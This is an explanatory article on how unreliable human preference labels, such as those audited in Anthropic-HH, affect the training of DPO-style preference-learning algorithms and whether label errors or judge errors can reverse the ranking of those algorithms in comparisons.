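# Whether Unreliable Human Feedback Leads Alignment Research to Rank Learning Algorithms Wrongly

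## How preference-learning algorithms are trained and compared

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly by training it on people's preferences. Annotators read a prompt with two responses, together called a preference pair, and record which response they prefer. This preference label marks one response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". A preference-learning algorithm trains a language model on these labeled pairs.

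Researchers have published dozens of preference-learning algorithms since 2023, and a new one usually earns attention by beating older ones on a public dataset. One popular choice is Anthropic-HH (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), which the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. It holds about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a label marking the preferred one. Auditors dispute a large minority of those labels. Bad labels are likely to produce worse models, but it is much less obvious that they lead researchers to pick the wrong algorithm.

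### From labels to a trained model

Most of these algorithms start from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

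The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on this gap, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes preferences under this model as "a noisy reflection" of underlying strengths.

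The older way to use the labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good responses. They then train a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the dataset, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Finally, they use a reinforcement-learning method, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), to adjust the first model so that its responses receive high reward. A penalty with weight $\beta$ limits how far the model drifts from its fine-tuned starting point, the reference model.

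Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a known result: the language model that best trades reward against drift has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solved for the reward, this equation has two parts: $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, plus a term $\beta \log Z(x)$ that is the same for every response to the prompt. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language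 model itself. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training, and let the ratio $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measure how much likelier it makes a response than the reference model does. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_c) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_r)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all preference pairs, and each $\beta \log \rho_\theta$ term acts as an implicit reward. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The update is largest for pairs whose implicit rewards contradict the label, which sometimes happens because the label is wrong.

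### Seven relatives of DPO

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tests DPO and seven other algorithms on the same four datasets.

- IPO (identity preference optimization) uses a squared error, so training aims at a fixed gap between the two responses and not at an ever wider one.
- KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) drops the pairing and scores each response alone as desirable or undesirable, with a loss modelled on the psychology of gains and losses.
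- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge loss, which stops pushing once the chosen response leads by a set margin, plus a regularization term.
- CPO (contrastive preference optimization) removes the reference model from DPO's loss and adds a term that keeps the chosen response likely.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) merges preference learning with ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response, and also needs no reference model.
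- AOT (alignment via optimal transport) compares the whole distribution of rewards for chosen responses with the distribution for rejected ones.
- rDPO (robust DPO) corrects DPO's loss for an assumed rate of random flips, meaning label errors that strike every pair with the same probability.

Some of these changes respond directly to doubts about the labels or the Bradley–Terry model. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), IPO was designed to do without Bradley–Terry. The survey also describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO could avoid the problem. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) keeps Bradley–Terry but assumes that some labels have been randomly flipped.

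Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the initial model and the data. If he is right, the true gaps between algorithms are often small, and a small distortion could put two of them in the wrong order.

### What a typical comparison looks like

The DPO paper set the pattern. Rafailov and colleagues had no standard fine-tuned model for their Anthropic-HH test, so they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the chosen responses alone. They used the resulting model both as a baseline and as the reference model for DPO. Another baseline was the untuned Pythia with two examples in its prompt. The strongest was "best of 128", which draws 128 responses from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one scored highest by a reward model trained on the same preference data. They also tried a public PPO model trained on Anthropic-HH, but found no prompt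 or sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) at which it beat the untuned Pythia, so they used best of 128 as a stand-in for PPO.

A judge is the person, language model or reward model that rates the trained models' responses in a test. Here the judge was GPT-4, which compared each method's responses with those labelled "chosen" in the test set. A method's win rate was the share of these comparisons it won, measured at the method's best temperature. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen responses, and it did about as well as best of 128 or better.

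Labels enter this experiment at three points:

- Training. The labels decide which responses the fine-tuned model imitates, what the reward model behind best of 128 learns, and the direction of every DPO update.
- Choice of settings. Researchers pick a temperature, a value of $\beta$ or a stopping point by looking at scores, and those scores often depend on labels. For rDPO, Chowdhury and colleagues propose to tune the assumed flip rate by cross-validation, that is, by checking candidate values on parts of the data held back from training. Those parts come from the same noisy source.
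- The test. In the DPO experiment the label selects the opponent. Where it is wrong, GPT-4 measures every method against the weaker of the two responses.

The judge's verdict is also a preference label, with its own possible errors. Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts against people's on a different task, summarizing Reddit posts. In the comparison of DPO with PPO, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, depending on the prompt, while people agreed with one another 65% of the time. This is reassuring about individual verdicts, but the ranking of the paper's two main methods depended on a few words in the prompt. DPO won 47% of comparisons when the prompt asked only for the better summary, and 54% when it also asked which summary was more concise. With human raters, DPO won 58%. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because it matched human judgments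 more closely, which seems a fair reason. The difference between the prompts is only seven points and may be partly due to chance.

A cheaper test, which needs no judge, is to set aside some preference pairs and count how often the trained model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. For example, a DPO model trained on the original Anthropic-HH reached 72% accuracy and one trained on a cleaned copy reached 83%, according to the October 2024 version of a paper that Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) later published as *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*. Each model was scored on its own test set, so the gain may come from a better model, a cleaner test set, or both.

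Accuracy also depends on how one uses the model to score responses. One way is to check whether the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model can fit IPO's loss perfectly on a pair and still fail this check. IPO's loss sets a fixed gap relative to the reference model, so if the reference model favors the rejected response strongly enough, the trained model will still favor it.

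Yeh and Li used GPT-4o as a judge on 200 test prompts per dataset. They also measured the average reward from a gold reward model, which is a reward model that an experiment treats as the truth, even though it may be wrong. Their win rates compare each algorithm trained on cleaned data with the same algorithm trained on the original data, so only the average reward allows different algorithms to be compared.

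### The worry, and what it claims

Yeh and colleagues raised the worry about comparisons in the 2024 version of their paper. They observed that researchers benchmark new algorithms on Anthropic-HH and treat the dataset as reliable. Most existing approaches, they wrote, "assume the human feedback datasets are noise-free". They released HH-Clean, their cleaned copy of the dataset, partly so that others could evaluate future methods on better data.

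Three different claims can hide in this, and they need different evidence.

The 2024 experiments support the claim that bad labels lower every algorithm's score. With GPT-4o as the judge, models trained on HH-Clean won or tied against models trained on the original data in 77% of comparisons for DPO, 73% for IPO, 72% for KTO and 71% for SLiC. But each comparison is between models trained with the same algorithm, so these results don't show whether bad labels change how the algorithms rank. If bad labels lowered the scores of DPO and KTO by ten points each, a developer choosing between them should still make the same choice.

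A stronger claim is that the ranking changes, so that algorithm A beats B under one set of labels but loses to B under another. Such a rank reversal requires label errors to harm some algorithms more than others, or a test that unfairly favours some of them. Evidence that cleaning the labels improves every algorithm does not show that a reversal occurred.

The remaining claim is that researchers can draw the wrong lesson from a ranking that is correct for one dataset. Suppose IPO beats DPO on Anthropic-HH every time the comparison is repeated. A researcher might conclude that IPO's squared error captures human preferences better in general. But the real reason may be that IPO fits wrong labels less tightly, in which case its advantage would shrink or vanish on good data. This claim and rank reversal are the two that concern rankings.

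### Why "noise-free" overstates it

An algorithm built on the Bradley–Terry model already assumes that labels are noisy, and that the probability of each label depends on the gap in reward between the two responses. Under the model, a person picks the response with the lower reward 27% of the time when the gap is 1, and nearly half the time when the gap is close to zero.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how often noisy preference labels differ from noiseless ones. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a small Qwen model, formed 300,000 pairs, and scored the responses with a large gold reward model. For the noiseless labels, they always labeled the higher-reward response the winner, and for the noisy labels, they drew each winner at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. The two sets of labels differed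 on 33.6% of the pairs.

So about 100,000 labels were "wrong" relative to the gold rewards, and all of them were just what the model predicts. Nobody had been careless or biased. Training coped, too: reward models trained on the noisy labels still improved with more data along a curve of the same shape, though the fit was a little looser. The figure of 33.6% is particular to this set-up. It depends on the scale of the gold model's rewards and on how alike the responses are, and all of these came from one model. (A constant gap of about 0.7 would produce the same rate.)

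DPO assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which all annotators share one set of rewards and the probability of each label depends only on the reward gap between the two responses. Under this model, errors are concentrated in close calls and almost disappear when one response is far better. A noise rate, the share of labels that are wrong relative to a stated reference, therefore cannot show on its own that the assumption has failed, because it does not show which labels are wrong. Random flips violate the assumption, since at a flip rate of 10% even a terrible response wins about one comparison in ten against an excellent one. Structured errors, which depend on the content of the pair, also violate it. For example, if annotators favour longer responses regardless of quality, the algorithm will learn to treat length as quality. Annotators with opposed tastes violate it too,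 because they do not share one set of rewards. How far real labels depart from the noise these algorithms assume is an open question.

The criticism that researchers assume labels are reliable applies more strongly to testing. Accuracy on held-out pairs counts every disagreement with a label as the model's mistake, even when the label is wrong by chance. If held-out labels were drawn the way Aouad and colleagues drew theirs, the gold reward model itself would score only about 66%, and no algorithm could do better except by luck.

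## How many preference labels are unreliable, and why

Preference datasets have no verified correct labels, so auditors have to compare the existing labels with a substitute, such as reward model scores, other people's judgments, or the same person's answer on another day. The share of labels that look unreliable depends heavily on which substitute they choose.

### Eight reward models vote on Anthropic-HH

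In the 2024 version of their paper, Yeh and colleagues checked the labels in Anthropic-HH against eight publicly available gold reward models. Each model scored both responses in a pair and counted as agreeing with the label if it scored the chosen response higher. The researchers then drew 40 pairs from each level of agreement for people to read.

| Reward models that agreed with the label | Share of the dataset | Share of the hand study |
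|---|---|---|
| None | 7.11% | 25% |
| One to three | 18.66% | 25% |
| Four to seven | 37.16% | 25% |
| All eight | 37.07% | 25% |

All eight models disagreed with the label on roughly 12,000 pairs, or about one in fourteen. Including those pairs, at least five of the eight models disagreed with the label on 25.8% of the dataset.

The "harmless" part of Anthropic-HH, where the label marks the less harmful response, did worse than the "helpful" part. This could be because a reward model gives one number for overall quality, so it may favour a useful answer over a safe one, while the annotators were asked to judge only safety. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators of the "harmless" part were more careless.

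The simulation by Aouad and colleagues showed that even a committee of perfect judges would oppose some labels, so 25.8% can't be taken as the noise rate of Anthropic-HH.

### What people saw in 160 pairs

Three annotators judged each of the 160 pairs in the hand study, which gave 480 annotations. The original annotators had to pick a winner, but these three could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". Yeh and colleagues traced the unreliable labels to six sources:

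- Mislabelling. A user planning dates calls board games a great idea and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" In the chosen response, the assistant claims to be an expert on board games and offers to design one. The rejected response suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together.
- High subjectivity and lack of context. A user wants more places to visit in San Diego. One response recommends Legoland and the zoo, the other shopping and craft beer, and the better answer depends on the visitor.
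- Different preference criteria. A user is looking for a program that reads books aloud. The chosen response asks about budget and file format, while the rejected one names some products straight away. Some people value precision here and others speed.
- Different thresholds. A newcomer to a city asks how to meet people, and neither response helps much. A strict annotator calls both bad, and a lenient one finds the chosen response slightly better.
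- Harmful suggestions in both responses. A user asks whether to rob a neighbour's house late at night, and both responses discuss the practicalities.
- Misinformation or irrelevance in both responses. A user explains a pun on "eight" and "ate", and both responses miss the joke.

The mix of sources depends on which pairs one looks at:

| Source | Pairs on which the annotators disagreed | Pairs on which they agreed that both responses were bad |
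|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 2% | 0% |
| Subjectivity and lack of context | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
| Both harmful | 0% | 39% |
| Both wrong or irrelevant | 4% | 36% |

Mislabelling hardly appears in this table, but it accounted for 64% of the pairs where no reward model agreed with the label and most of the annotators also disagreed with it. Plain mistakes and differences of opinion therefore seem to occur mostly in different pairs.

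The 64% comes from at most 40 pairs with no agreement, which the hand study deliberately over-sampled, so it is not a rate for the whole dataset. If 64% of all no-agreement pairs in Anthropic-HH were mislabelled, those mislabelled pairs would make up 4.6% of the dataset. Pairs with partial agreement surely contain some mistakes too, but the 64% can't be used to estimate how many.

Some of the "mistakes" are also debatable. The user who asked for "others" may have meant other board games, an ambiguity that Yeh and colleagues acknowledge in their notes on the example. (The main text of the published version removes the ambiguity by changing the question to one about "other activities".) In another case, a user asks how best to organize a funeral for a friend's relative. The chosen response recommends a funeral service provider, and the rejected one advises finding out what the friend wants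 first. Yeh and colleagues call the label a mistake because the rejected response is more respectful. That seems right to some readers, but the disagreement looks a lot like a difference in criteria.

Other labels are clearly wrong. When a user asked whether kicking a man in the face would make him fight less, the answer labelled as better was about spaceships and alien overlords, and the rejected answer was a short warning that the kick would probably provoke him.

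The version published in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, is a position paper about alignment data in general. Its main text keeps the six sources, their examples and both columns of the table above, but omits the reward models' vote and the 64% figure. It therefore explains why people disagree or reject both responses, but does not estimate how many labels are wrong. Yeh and colleagues also attribute part of the problem to the prompts. Casual greetings and requests to guess the user's eye colour are unlikely to produce a useful response, and a poor answer early in a conversation becomes part of the prompt for the next one.

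### How far to trust the reward models

If each of the eight models agreed with 70% of the labels and their disagreements were independent, all eight would disagree with the label on about 7 pairs in 100,000. The actual figure was 7,110, so the disagreements clearly had a common cause. The rejected response may really have been better, or the models may share a preference that the annotator did not have.

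The models probably favor similar responses because they were trained on overlapping data. At least five of the eight were trained on Anthropic-HH itself, so the audit partly checks the dataset's labels against models that learned from them. One of these five was trained on a mix of Anthropic-HH and seven other datasets, including UltraFeedback, whose scores come from GPT-4. When that model disagrees with a human label, it may just be reproducing GPT-4's judgment.

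The circularity can also cause the audit to miss real errors, as well as report false ones. If the annotators of Anthropic-HH tended to reward a confident tone, a model trained on their labels would learn to do the same, and it would agree with the labels that were wrong for that reason. Structured errors like these are the hardest for this kind of audit to find, so full agreement on 37% of pairs is weak evidence that those labels are right.

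When a model disagrees with a label, the disagreement is more informative in one respect if the model was trained on Anthropic-HH, because training pushed it towards agreeing with the labels. A label it still disagrees with probably goes against the pattern in the rest of the data. But annotators with unusual tastes also produce such labels, and we can't tell those from mistakes by looking at the vote.

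The hand study provides a check that doesn't depend on the committee's models, but it involved only three people. Replacing the committee with a stronger language model would not resolve the problem. Yeh and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4, asked repeatedly to choose between two subtly different responses, chose each about half the time. The committee's votes also guided the cleaning of HH-Clean, so any biases the models share can affect its labels.

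### How often people agree

Research on noise-resistant algorithms often starts from higher estimates. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) puts the noise in preference data at 20% to 40% for both human and AI annotators, but later gives a range of 20% to 30%. The 20% to 40% figure comes from seven papers it cites, not from its own measurements. *ROPO* also assumes that labels are flipped at random, which it justifies as the standard assumption in research on noisy labels.

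One way to arrive at a noise rate is to work backwards from how often people agree. Suppose every pair has a correct answer, and each annotator independently misses it with probability $e$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

A noise rate of 20% gives 68% agreement, and a noise rate of 40% gives 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The people who judged summaries for Rafailov and colleagues agreed 65% of the time, which would correspond to a noise rate of about 23%.

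*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) measured how often people agreed when comparing responses to general instructions. Crowdworkers compared 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and could call a pair equal. The researchers combined three people's answers into a reference and compared a fourth person's answer with it, giving half a point when only one of the two was "equal". The fourth person scored 62.7%. That is only about 8 percentage points above the score of someone answering at random in the same proportions as the reference, who would have scored about 55% because 31% of the reference answers were ties.

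They also asked a separate group of crowdworkers to rate each response on its own from 1 to 7, and checked whether the ratings implied the same order as the direct comparisons. The ratings and comparisons conflicted on about 60% of pairs. Most of these conflicts were mild, since on 45% of all pairs one method produced a winner and the other a tie. The two methods gave opposite winners on 14.2% of pairs, which is about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

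Some of this is ordinary disagreement, because different people rated and compared the responses. But in a parallel test with 42,000 comparisons, GPT-3.5 did both, and its ratings contradicted its rankings on 38% of the pairs where both gave a winner. The form of the question itself seems to matter. In one human example, the annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the responses separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

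The ties matter because some datasets, such as Anthropic-HH, record a winner for every pair. If Anthropic-HH's annotators found the same share of pairs equal as the crowdworkers in this experiment did, nearly a third of its labels are arbitrary.

### Error, disagreement or no preference

The formula above assumes that every pair has a correct answer. But 65% agreement would also result if nobody made mistakes and, in each pair, 77% of people preferred one response and 23% preferred the other. It would also result if everyone shared a clear preference on 30% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. Agreement figures alone cannot distinguish between error, disagreement and absent preference, and calling a label wrong means something different in each case.

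If the cause is error, the label is wrong in the everyday sense. The annotator misread the responses or clicked the wrong button, and would probably take the label back if asked. An auditor who flips it improves the data. The answer about alien overlords is an example.

Researchers who work on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems reflect the values of many different people, hold that disagreement often reflects real differences in values. The audit by Yeh and colleagues gives this view considerable support. Subjectivity, different criteria and different thresholds together account for 94% of the cases where their annotators disagreed. For example, preferring shopping to Legoland on a visit to San Diego is a matter of taste, not a mistake.

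On this view, a label is wrong only if it misreports what the annotator preferred. Labels can still be compared with the majority's preference, but the resulting "noise rate" partly reflects the size of the minority. Flipping the minority's labels would make the dataset more uniform but not more accurate. The view's weakness is that almost any label can be defended as a real preference, because when only one person has judged a pair, a careless label looks the same as one that reflects an unusual taste.

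In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to question both accounts' assumption that annotators have preferences to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found only a weak correlation between people's answers to the same political questions at different times, which suggests that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Later research found that people often construct a preference on the spot, so the wording of a question or the order of the options can change their answers.

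To look for this in alignment data, they used two newer datasets that contain scores rather than pairwise choices. PRISM holds the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries, and PluriHarms holds ratings of how harmful a prompt is. They searched for cases where one person had scored two very similar items, and counted the scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The scores were inconsistent in 20% of such cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

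In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and response were exactly the same each time. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning the content gave no basis for a stable preference. They attributed another 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real opinion that was still forming.

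These shares describe only cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all annotations lack an underlying preference. Scores may also be less stable than choices. Someone who scores a greeting anywhere from 10 to 100 might still pick the same winner every time when comparing responses side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

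Their results for PluriHarms suggest that inconsistency does not simply average out. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so inattention may not explain them. The rating scale may explain part of the gap between the two halves, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent and will also appear strict.

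When an annotator has no preference between two responses, the label is neither right nor wrong. Flipping it replaces one arbitrary label with another, so it makes more sense to drop the pair or give it less weight. If the annotator chose purely at random, DPO's assumptions still hold, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even chance of choosing either of two responses with equal reward. The assumptions fail if the wording or the order of the responses decided the choice, because the same influence then biases many labels in the same direction.

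Some disagreements are hard to classify even with good data. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading perfectly consistently. Yeh and colleagues would classify this as a difference in preference criteria, and a pluralist might see two sets of values. Ghafouri and colleagues see a badly specified question, which calls for clearer instructions rather than a model that accommodates both groups.

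Asking annotators the same question repeatedly would help to sort the rest. An annotator who gives the same answer twice, against the majority, probably has a different preference, while one whose answer keeps changing probably has no stable preference. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used datasets rarely include repeated judgments of the same response by the same person. A quarter of Anthropic-HH labels conflicted with most of the reward models, and nobody can yet say how many of those labels are errors, how many reflect minority tastes and how many record no preference.

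## How wrong labels in a test can reorder algorithms

Suppose the models from two algorithms are fully trained and only the test is unreliable, because some of the held-out preference labels are wrong or the judge makes mistakes. The test may still rank the better algorithm first. Whether it does depends partly on how many errors there are, but much more on which pairs they affect.

### Random flips shrink the gaps

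Let $a$ be a model's true accuracy, the share of test pairs on which it picks the better response, and let $e$ be the noise rate. Suppose the errors are random flips. The model agrees with a label when both are right, which happens with probability $a(1-e)$, or when both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-a)e$. (A pair has only two responses, so two wrong answers always coincide.) The measured accuracy is the sum of the two:

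$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

The gap between two models is therefore multiplied by $1-2e$. When the noise rate is below one half, this factor is positive and the expected order stays the same. At one half, every model scores 50%, and above it the order reverses.

For example, let algorithm A have a true accuracy of 75% and algorithm B 72%. At a noise rate of 25% they score 62.5% and 61%. A is still ahead, but by 1.5 points instead of 3, and a smaller gap is harder to tell from luck. If each model has its own independent sample of $n$ test pairs, a gap between measured accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ is significant at the 95% level when

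$$n \ge \frac{1.96^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With perfect labels this gives about 1,660 pairs per model, and with noisy labels about 8,060. Halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs needed, and the rest of the increase arises because scores near 50% vary more by chance. Tests of these sizes would detect the gap only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly twice as many pairs.

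In practice, researchers usually test both models on the same pairs, which requires fewer pairs because only those on which the models differ affect the gap. If A alone is right on 9% of pairs and B alone on 6%, the gap is again 3 points, and the noise raises the number of pairs needed from about 640 to about 2,560, still a fourfold increase.

The formula also applies to a judge that errs at random, with the win rate in place of accuracy. In the DPO paper's summary test, DPO's win rate against PPO was 58% with human raters. If the raters were right and GPT-4's disagreements with them were random errors, DPO's win rate with GPT-4 as judge should have been about 53%. One GPT-4 prompt gave a result close to that, but the other gave 47%. Random errors pull a win rate towards 50% but not past it, so the 47% must come from chance or from a systematic difference between GPT-4's judgments and the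 raters'.

When test labels are noisy, researchers can ask several people about each pair and take the majority, or spread the same number of labels over more pairs, with one label each. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that the second approach more reliably identifies the better of two binary classifiers, provided the total number of labels is large enough. A binary classifier is a model that chooses between two answers, such as one that picks the preferred response in a pair.

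In the example with A and B, three independent votes per pair cut the noise rate from 25% to 15.6% and widen the measured gap from 1.5 to 2.1 points. The test then needs about 4,040 pairs per model instead of 8,060, but those pairs require about 12,100 labels, compared with 8,060 at one label each. For a fixed number of labels, taking three votes per pair widens the gap by a factor of at most 1.5, but it also cuts the number of pairs to a third, which raises the chance error by a factor of 1.73.

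Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result also holds for small budgets, and they found no exception in a numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of settings. The result does not apply if the researcher needs to know the accuracy and not just the order, or if new test items are expensive. It also assumes that an annotator is more likely to be right than wrong on every item. Collecting more votes or more pairs will not help when most people would make the same mistake.

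### When a few votes decide the winner

Random errors matter most when two models are nearly tied, as the top models in a ranking often are. On the public website Chatbot Arena, users compare responses from two chatbots and vote for one. The site scores each chatbot by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, asked how few votes they would have to remove to change the leader. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two chatbots, removed the most influential votes and recomputed the scores to confirm the change.

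| Source of the comparisons | Who decided | Removals that change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |
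| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |

In each of the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, a leading version of GPT-4 had lost to a far weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Removing those two votes moved the GPT-4 version from second place to first.

The 0.003% figure comes from a worst-case search, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. In the basketball row, 17 games out of 109,892 decide which team comes first, even though nobody doubts that the league records the right winners. The fragility on Chatbot Arena is therefore mainly evidence that two versions of the same model were almost level, and says little about the quality of the votes. MT-Bench held up much better, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert annotators and its 80 carefully written questions. It also covers only six models, so the top two may be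 further apart.

More ordinary noise can also change models' ranks. Huang and colleagues report that when Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, two models moved by up to five places. About half of the random votes would match the originals by chance, so this amounts to flipping only about 5% of the votes. The result is consistent with the accuracy formula, which determines only the expected order.

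### Structured errors can reverse the order

Now suppose the annotators tend to choose the longer response, and this makes 20% of the test labels wrong. A and B are equally accurate on the other 80% of pairs. On the mislabelled pairs, where the shorter response is better, A usually picks the shorter response and B usually picks the longer one.

| | Right on the 80% with correct labels | Right on the 20% with wrong labels | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
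|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 80% | 70% | 78% | 70% |
| Algorithm B | 80% | 30% | 70% | 78% |

A is eight points better than B but scores eight points lower on the test. On the mislabelled pairs, the test scores every choice in reverse, marking right answers wrong and wrong answers right. If the same number of labels had been flipped at random, A would have scored 66.8% and B 62%, which is the correct order. The noise rate is 20% in both cases, so a researcher who knew it still couldn't tell whether to trust the ranking.

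A larger test makes the wrong ranking more likely, because adding pairs reduces random error but not the bias from wrong labels. With a few dozen pairs, A might still come out ahead by luck, but with 10,000 it almost certainly would not.

How large must the biased share be? Let $s$ be the share of pairs that the bias mislabels, $\Delta_c$ A's true lead on the correctly labelled pairs, and $\Delta_b$ its true lead on the mislabelled ones. Then

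$$\text{true gap} = (1-s)\,\Delta_c + s\,\Delta_b, \qquad \text{measured gap} = (1-s)\,\Delta_c - s\,\Delta_b$$

In the table $\Delta_c$ is zero, so any share of biased pairs would reverse the order. If A led by 3 points on the correctly labelled pairs, and still by 40 points on the others, the order would reverse once the bias mislabelled about 7% of pairs. If it mislabelled 20%, A would need to lead by more than 10 points on the correctly labelled pairs to stay in front. A 40-point difference on the biased pairs is large, and two algorithms that treat length alike would keep their order under the same labels.

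A reversal does not even require a group of pairs on which most labels are wrong. Dorner and Hardt derive a more general condition. Let $u_A$ be the share of pairs on which only A is right, $u_B$ the share on which only B is right, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ the noise rates on those two groups. The expected measured gap is

$$(1-2e_A)\,u_A - (1-2e_B)\,u_B$$

Suppose algorithm A alone is right on 10% of pairs, mostly close calls, and annotators mislabel 40% of these. Algorithm B alone is right on 8%, mostly clearer cases, and annotators mislabel 20% of these. A's true accuracy is 2 points higher than B's, but its measured accuracy is 2.8 points lower, even though annotators are right more often than wrong on both sets of pairs.

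This is one of the cases where repeated labels can correct a ranking, because with enough votes per pair the majority would be right on both groups. Three votes per pair make the measured gap slightly worse, at 3.4 points, and the ranking becomes correct only at about 40.

Dorner and Hardt consider such cases unusual. A strong classifier tends to fail on the hardest items, where annotators also make most of their errors. The noise then falls mainly on the pairs where the weaker classifier happens to be right, which helps the stronger one. Their argument is plausible for many tests, but it fails if the weaker classifier has learned the annotators' mistakes, which can easily happen in preference learning.

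### Errors shared by the training labels and the judge

The length-bias example depends on A and B differing most on exactly the pairs that the test mislabels. There would be little reason to expect this if the test's errors were unrelated to the training data. But researchers usually split one dataset into a training part and a test part, so the same annotators label both. If those annotators favour length, the labels in both parts will share that bias. An algorithm that follows its training labels closely will learn the bias and score well for it, while one that successfully ignores the bias, as it was designed to, will score worse.

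Random flips are much less dangerous here because they follow no rule that a model could learn. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on randomly flipped labels. The models mostly became less certain and did not reverse their predictions.

Replacing the human annotators with a language model still leaves the training labels and test verdicts linked if the same model, or a closely related one, also acts as the judge. A researcher who trains on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores and then tests with a GPT-4 judge is relying on much the same preferences in both steps. According to Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, language-model labels can be biased towards longer answers, answers from similar models and whichever answer comes first. They add that mixing a few human labels into a large set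 of such labels does not generally remove the bias.

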